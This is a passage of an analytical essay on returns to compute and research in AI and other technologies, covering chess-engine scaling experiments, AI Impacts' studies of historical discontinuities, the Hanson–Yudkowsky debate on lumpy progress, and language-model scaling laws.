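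One reason for the disagreement is that the value of a doubling isn't constant. A LessWrong contributor called Hippke measured this with Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, by making it play against copies of itself that had half as much time. The results, from Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), cover twelve successive halvings:

| Positions examined per move | Fall in Elo rating | Average loss per halving |
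|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

A steady gain per doubling therefore holds only approximately, and over a limited range. At the top of the range, returns to hardware are worse than logarithmic. Gains start to flatten at different points for different programs. Houdini 3, a 2013 program, kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions a move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

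The same experiment shows what a modern program could have done on an old machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) first estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. The 2021 version used the program's measured speed on old processors and moved the date to 1997. PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly nine years of hardware progress. The estimate has errors in both directions. The test favoured Stockfish by giving it a gigabyte of memory, which Hippke admitted was almost unheard of on a machine from 1994, although memory seems to affect ratings very little. It also held Stockfish back, because nobody had adapted the program to the old processors, and doing so might have made it a few times faster.

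Testing an old program on a new machine proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure how much weaker it was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute (five doublings) to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times as fast (three doublings). Hippke attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement in rating points to software, depending on the ratings used.

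These games were very fast, and the result may not hold for slower ones. The comparison also leaves out some of the compute involved. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which takes a great deal of compute to train. Some of the apparent software gain therefore comes from the hardware used for training.

Christiano had prompted this second round of experiments by offering a prize of up to $10,000. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) pointed out that new programs are better partly because programmers designed them for bigger computers. Running a new program on an old machine shows how much better programmers have become at the old task. Running an old program on a new machine makes software progress look larger, because the old program was designed for less compute. Christiano particularly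 wanted the first measurement because it is a better guide to what a huge increase in software research would achieve.

Several readers doubted that Christiano could find the answer by studying chess. One objected that people had chosen to study chess because its progress was slow and steady, whereas in some fields a single paper cuts the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems anyone cared about. Another reader brought up Go, where a program with a trained neural network can reach a strong amateur level on one processor core while barely searching ahead. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters, and no realistic amount of hardware would have made up for their software. But training the network was impractical until hardware improved.

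### Why would hardware and software improve at similar rates?

Robin Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's report through MIRI's private mailing list and noticed that chips and algorithms seemed to improve at rates within a factor of two of each other. This looked like a coincidence, because huge companies make chips with enormous factories and tight coordination, whereas algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considered several common causes. Many digital technologies do not improve quickly, so being digital did not seem to explain the similarity. Better programming tools might help both fields, or better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but neither explanation matched what he had heard from people in the industry.

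Hanson preferred the idea that hardware progress drives software progress. Researchers may always have more ideas for better algorithms than they have the computing power to test, so each new generation of machines lets them try more. Or they may already know of algorithms that are better only on bigger machines, and Christiano later tried to isolate this kind of adaptation. If Hanson is right, software progress should slow down when hardware progress does, governments should subsidise research on chips before research on algorithms, and self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains.

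Sherry and Thompson's survey makes the coincidence less striking, since about half of their algorithm families hardly improved while hardware got much faster. It also counts somewhat against Hanson's explanation that hardware was the common cause, because improvements became rarer after the 1970s even though computers kept getting faster. But his explanation is much more plausible in chess programming and machine learning, where researchers have to run their ideas to find out whether they work, than in sorting, where a mathematician can devise a better method with pencil and paper.

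## Does technological progress come in sudden jumps?

Software has improved in both small and large steps. The size of the steps in AI progress affects how much warning people would get, so Yudkowsky asked whether the early stages of an intelligence explosion would be smooth or jerky. AI Impacts looked for an answer in the history of other technologies. If technologies rarely jump far ahead of their earlier trends, an abrupt jump in AI is unlikely too, unless something makes AI an exception.

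AI Impacts began publishing on sudden jumps in technological progress in early 2015. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses the frequency of past jumps as a starting estimate of how likely one is in AI, which researchers can then adjust using evidence about AI itself. The group thought that AI that arrived in a jump would probably come sooner than people predicted, shift more power and be more dangerous. The project took up Yudkowsky's question, but it compared output with time, whereas he had wanted to compare it with investment.

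In August 2015, AI Impacts offered the public $50 to $500 for each good example of a sudden jump in technological progress (Grace 2015, *Introducing research bounties*). It guessed that it would pay about $500 for an example as good as nuclear weapons. The only other good example it knew of was high-temperature superconductors. By the end of 2019 it had collected around ninety suggestions from the bounties, social media and its own searches, and had yet to fully investigate about fifty of them.

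### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump in a technological measure, sized by the years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure:

1. Choose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one person can clean in a day, and collect its past values.
2. For each new value, estimate the trend up to that point. The researchers usually treated it as a straight line or an exponential curve, and started a new trend if the pace had clearly changed.
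3. Divide the gain by the earlier yearly rate, then subtract the years that have passed since the last value.
4. Call the discontinuity moderate if it comes to between 10 and 100 years, and large if it comes to 100 or more.
5. Judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it. If so, the discontinuity is "robust".

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

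In round figures, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to 4,500 with nuclear weapons in 1945. If the earlier trend was exponential, power doubled every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at that rate. If the trend was linear, power rose by 0.0015 a year, and the same gain would have taken 3 million years.

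AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous exponential trend. With a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, the jump is still more than 3,000 years. The bomb is a large discontinuity under all of these assumptions, but the classification of a smaller jump can depend on which trend is chosen.

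### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities. Another 53 caused smaller or less robust ones, including five that were robust and worth between 10 and 100 years of progress.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
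| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
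| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from gradual progress that had not yet shown up in the measure. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been improving for 16 years, but they could not set an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners averaged by about 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast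 to cross an ocean at all, and Grace thought that anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the resulting jump in speed.

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. Royal Navy ships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. The curve did not continue, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

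The jump in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, followed a scientific surprise. Physicists believed that superconduction was impossible above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found it in a ceramic at around that temperature, and the next year a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin. Progress stayed fast afterwards, at 5.7 kelvin a year compared with 0.41 before the jump. Grace noticed that jumps and changes of pace often came together. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. She had not checked the pattern carefully, but if it is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

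AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons mainly to physics, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Spending may also have contributed, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* also suggests that physicists discovered the possibility only after such bombs were already worth building, so there was no long period of smaller investments.

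Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and Fermi's pile is about how quickly a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. The jump in explosive power is a different discontinuity, so it is not evidence for his analogy.

### How likely is a jump in AI?

The 2020 results give several possible base rates. Large, robust discontinuities occurred in 32 per cent of the trends, but the rate per trend was only about 0.1 per cent per year, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent over the next twenty years. They accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend. This figure is probably the most useful for asking whether AI would reach a particular level, such as human level, in a jump.

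AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate of discontinuities "extremely low" and found no compelling argument that AI was an exception. In 2020, Grace said discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, though still not very common.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly studied cases that somebody had already suggested might be discontinuous. The group described its results as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big (24 per cent of the sample), including those in printing,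 aviation, radar and transistors.

Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust discontinuity. That is 4 of the 50 technologies, which he rounded up to about 10 per cent. For AI he raised the estimate to 30 per cent, but admitted he had no principled way to make the adjustment. His sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but his measurements are weaker because he mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article and used his judgement.

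An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects had eight technologies in common. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three of them, though all three were large and robust. That fits Sempere's guess of a third reasonably well, but eight cases are too few to settle it. The researcher also objected that some of Sempere's categories were very broad. "Robotics", for example, covers so many technologies that one of them is likely to have jumped at some point, even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of both the broad and the narrow categories.

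The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of technologies. The 1858 telegraph cable was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, which is what AI Impacts timed. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. In Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, the Great Eastern is only about 40 years ahead of trend by length, but 400 by weight. Nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that making a nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while the TNT itself cost about $10,400 (both in 2014 dollars). The TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the true costs may have been closer.

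Most jumps were in product features that people were not mainly trying to improve, such as a ship's size. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. This is some evidence for smooth progress in AI, since developers are trying to improve overall ability. The two AI trends in the study were also fairly smooth. Chess ratings never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when Hinton's team won the 2012 contest, although the image recognition trend before that win covered only two years.

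However, years of progress are a poor unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves so fast. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one reader imagined a secret US project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. AI developers were then increasing their compute so quickly that this 10,000-fold increase equalled slightly less than four years of progress. The project would change the world, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

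Readers also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was ten times the size of the largest model four months earlier. Sempere thought it might be a discontinuity. One reader replied that OpenAI had just spent more to follow a known trend, so any jump was in spending rather than technology. Another pointed out that several of AI Impacts' own cases also came from jumps in spending. The distinction is useful for predicting AI, because large investments are easier to foresee than discoveries, but it matters less to people who have to deal with the result.

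Another reader thought the idea of continuity was nearly useless for judging the risks of AI. The reader argued that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost any development look gradual, but that the Aztecs did not experience progress in large ships as gradual.

### What a smooth curve can hide

As with Moore's law, a smooth record of output doesn't reveal the return on research if the amount of research was growing too. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every two years. The elasticity depends on how quickly cumulative research was doubling over the same period:

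| Cumulative research doubles every | Elasticity of performance | If the technology did its own research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 | Faster than exponential growth |
| 2 years | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 1 year | 0.5 | Growth at a falling percentage rate |

All three rows produce the same graph of performance over time, and AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in any of them. Similarly, a jump might come from an unusually good return on ordinary research or from a sudden increase in spending with poor returns.

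Yudkowsky faced this problem in his argument from human evolution. Hominid brains seem to have grown at an increasing rate, which looks like a rising return. But as hominids did more with their brains, competition between them probably depended more on intelligence, so natural selection for intelligence grew stronger. The fossils could therefore reflect a constant return on increasingly strong selection.

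He still thought he could rule out a steeply falling return. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and needs about 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. Mutations with smaller benefits spread more slowly and are more likely to disappear, so if the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far, brains would have nearly stopped evolving. That argument works because biologists have equations for what selection can do in a given time, and nobody has comparable equations for research on ships or explosives.

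An intelligence explosion also need not involve a discontinuity. The LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. The runaway version of Moore's law is fast but continuous. Each doubling equals 18 months of progress at the original rate, however quickly it arrives. If AI Impacts had one measurement for each doubling, none would be more than 18 months ahead of the trend, even as computing speed approached infinity, but with one measurement a year, the same history would contain an enormous jump.

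Human researchers did the work in all these cases, so the historical record is better evidence about sudden discoveries than about feedback. Sempere noted that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

### Would one project pull far ahead?

Jumps also matter to whether an intelligence explosion would be local (inside one project) or global (across many). A project that makes a large, unexpected advance can leave its competitors behind, while small advances are more likely to be spread among many teams.

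Yudkowsky approached the question by asking why the country with the most knowledge does not pull steadily ahead of the rest, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could easily import what other countries had already learned. By contrast, hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their useful mutations could not pass to another species.

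Yudkowsky then described two extremes. In the local one, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that they cannot share improvements. One project finds an algorithm that raises k above 1, and its seven-day lead grows until the project can shut down or restrict its rivals. In the global one, many similar AIs trade improvements, and those that fall behind catch up easily. He leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very high returns, but the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded him that the global one was at least conceivable.

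High returns favour the leader, as the runaway model illustrates. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart and share nothing. Under an ordinary Moore's law, the leader's computers are always about 12 per cent faster than the follower's. In the runaway model, speed is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. The leader's computers are 8 per cent faster when it has 36 months to go, twice as fast with three months to go, and four times as fast with one. If the follower can copy the leader's improvements, the gap is smaller, so the outcome also depends on secrecy.

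Hanson expected AI to change the world quickly, but not through a single project. About a decade after his debate with Yudkowsky, he wrote in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* that the main reason to expect an explosion within one project is a belief that AI progress is unusually "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large packages. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of locomotives, whose performance improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total gain.

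Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that used no human knowledge of Go and quickly became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should not change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields have almost the same distribution, in which many papers get few citations and a few get many. He argued that if machine learning advanced in larger lumps than other fields, its citations should be more concentrated. He expected that they were not, but gave no separate figures for machine learning.

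A serious weakness of the test is that papers with many citations tend to attract more, which could produce the same curve in every field even if some fields made much larger discoveries. Hanson acknowledged a version of this problem, in which citations reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution, but thought it unlikely.

Another of his readers objected that many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and that although none of them produced a nuclear explosion on its own, together they took the yield from nothing to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Evenly sized innovations can therefore produce a jump in what a technology does. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) repeated that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for long. A reader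 responded that these are not independent, since an AI that could improve itself broadly would probably also produce lumpy progress.

The AI industry today fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

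Other developers are not far behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

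It is hard to say how long a lead would have to be to matter. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive, and that the lead would have to be much longer for any other technology. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Several readers doubted that it could have defeated the Soviet Union in that time, because it had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and only slow aircraft to deliver them. One of them added that software is different because it is trivial to mass-produce once someone has written the code.

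A lead of a few weeks or months in AI might therefore matter more than the same lead in weapons. The ECI gaps cover only models that outsiders can test, so they could miss a project that kept its best system private. AI capabilities have also been improving faster recently, so the same gap in months represents a growing difference in ability.

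## How much does more computing power improve an AI system?

Since 2017, machine learning researchers have drawn the kind of growth curves Yudkowsky wanted, with computing power as the investment. They train many versions of one system, varying only its size, data or compute, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the model's error from these quantities. Because the researchers choose how much compute each version gets, they can separate the effect of hardware from that of better software, which is very hard to do with a trend over time.

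Researchers did the main studies to help engineers plan, not to answer Yudkowsky's question. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it needs to know in advance how big to make the model and how much data to use.

### Error falls as a power of scale

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language prediction, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For each task, they took samples of a large dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each sample. The experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips.

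On every task, error followed a power law. It was proportional to m^−β, where m is the number of training examples and β is a constant. Theory had suggested that β would be 0.5 or 1, but the measured values mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For the image classifier, β was 0.309, so halving the error takes about 9 times as much data, whereas halving the loss in word prediction, where β was 0.066, takes about 39,000 times as much.

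Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that were always true, better software would help equally at every scale, and the return on extra data would stay the same. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is probably one exception. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that its advantage grows with compute.

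In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to transformers. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token.

| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss from one doubling |
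|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5 per cent |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6 per cent |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3 per cent |

Each row assumes that nothing else limits the model. Ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. For a budget ten times larger, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much data. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. This explains why the recommendation favours size even though data has the larger exponent in the table, an apparent contradiction that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

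The recommendation to increase model size faster than training data was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways, and each time found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The best number of parameters rose as compute to the power 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 in the earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used much smaller models. They had also planned every training run as if it would be long, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

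Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored higher than Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

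### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its finite training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

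DeepMind's published constants were not quite right. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, an Epoch AI study, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, the figure its other two methods supported. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. They had also rounded the constants too much.

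The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, and its best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. Running a transformer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from the result takes about four more, so training compute, C, is about 6ND. For a given C, loss is lowest when N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. The part of the loss above E then falls as C^−0.178, where 0.178 is αβ/(α + β).

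| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.31 | 10.0 per cent |
| 10²² | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 2.14 | 11.8 per cent |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.96 | 14.1 per cent |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8 per cent |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.82 | 16.2 per cent |

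Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss that better training could remove, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10²¹ to 10²² operations lowers the loss by 0.16, while going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ lowers it by only 0.05. The second step takes a thousand times as much additional compute and brings less than a third of the improvement.

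The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. DeepMind's runs at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations. At 10²⁵, the original constants would give a loss of 1.84 instead of 1.91, a difference larger than the gain from the last tenfold increase. Scaling laws are also unproved summaries of experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local models because the slope can change from one range or type of experiment to another.

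### Compute, difficulty and playing strength

Language is a messy test of returns to compute because nobody knows how hard it is to predict a given text. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) instead used Hex, a game whose difficulty is easy to adjust. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time in all, which was feasible on hobbyist-scale hardware.

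Over most of the range, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games. Christiano pointed out to Jones that the same win rate arises in a very simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Jones didn't claim that Hex programs work this way. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

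Each time the board grew one step wider, perfect play needed 7 times as much compute. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and Jones saw no sudden jumps in performance as compute or board size increased.

This bears on the fizzle argument's assumption that searches grow exponentially. Going from an 8×8 board to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so the number of ways to fill the board multiplies by about 129 million. The compute needed multiplied by only 7, so learning avoided nearly all of that search. Even so, multiplying by 7 at every step is exponential growth. If the pattern continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 board.

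### Is this a fizzle?

If returns were logarithmic, as in the fizzle, every tenfold increase in compute would produce the same improvement. Language models do worse than that when measured by loss. Starting from 10²¹ operations, successive tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.16, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.05. Someone who believed in the fizzle in 2013 could reasonably say that these experiments confirm it.

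A low loss isn't a goal in itself, and the return depends heavily on what we measure. In one experiment, Hestness and colleagues counted how often their image classifier's first guess was wrong and how often all of its first five guesses were wrong. With the same networks and pictures, halving the first kind of error takes about 9 times as much data, while halving the second takes only about 4 times as much.

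Small gains in accuracy can also make a large difference on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step correctly with probability p and can't recover from a mistake. It completes H steps with probability p^H. The longest task that it completes with probability s is therefore H = ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, the results are:

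| Accuracy per step | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 7 steps |
| 99 per cent | 69 steps |
| 99.9 per cent | 693 steps |
| 99.99 per cent | 6,931 steps |

A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent on a test of single steps gains less than one percentage point, but it can now do a task ten times as long.

Real models do not have a constant error rate, so Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although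 each family had only three or four sizes. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and making them larger did not fix this.

This supports the general point more than the exact formula. An agent that can correct its errors will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose errors multiply will do worse.

A more direct test uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure using mostly software tasks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so the differences come mainly from compute. The elasticity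 of time horizon with respect to compute was about 0.45, which means that ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

That return is much better than logarithmic but still less than proportional, and the estimate is based on only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues estimated Qwen's time horizons from other test scores and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models, perhaps partly because Llama's developers used the same training text for every size, which left the biggest models with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this reduced the levelling off but did not eliminate it.

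The fizzle argument therefore needs a further step linking loss to something people care about, which its defenders have not supplied. The opposite conclusion also needs a further step. If the value of an AI were proportional to its time horizon, an elasticity below 1 would make a hardware-only loop slow down. An AI that can finish a month-long project may be worth far more than many that can only finish a day's work, but the experiments do not measure how much more.

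### One scale for many tests

Individual tests are a poor guide to long-run returns because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, is meant to solve this by putting models and tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It is meant partly to detect an acceleration in AI progress, which might happen, for example, if AI systems did AI research. This makes it closer to Yudkowsky's concerns than the earlier scaling laws.

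The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts that the model's score will be σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better should score 73 per cent, and one two units better should score 88 per cent. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores.

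Ho and colleagues compared 179 models using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Their method can compare two models that share no benchmarks by using other models tested on benchmarks from both sets. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public ECI uses the same method with smaller units.

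The method estimates capability without using training compute, so any relationship between capability and compute is a finding and not an assumption. Ho and colleagues plotted capability against compute in three families of Llama models, with four models in each. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units, which is over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The figure varied from 0.28 to 0.46 between families, and the researchers could not explain why it was so low for Llama 3.1.

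They also found that each additional unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. Together, the two results imply that ten times as much compute should multiply the time horizon by 2.8 to 5.5, depending on the model family. The low end matches the estimate of Whitfill and colleagues, but the match is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on Llama 3.1 and METR's tasks.

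A straight line against the logarithm of compute resembles the fizzle's logarithmic return only if each point of the index is treated as equally valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead defines capability as e^ECI, so that each point multiplies capability by the same factor. The elasticity is then about 6.5, but it would have been 13 for the same models if Epoch AI had made its points half the size.

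| Measure | Effect of ten times more compute | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, at 10²⁴ operations | Falls by 0.05 | Worse than logarithmic |
| ECI | Rises by about 15 points | Logarithmic |
| Time horizon | About 3 to 5 times as long | Less than proportional |
| Odds of beating a fixed opponent at Hex | 10 to 18 times as high | Proportional or better |
| e^ECI | About 3 million times as high | Far more than proportional |

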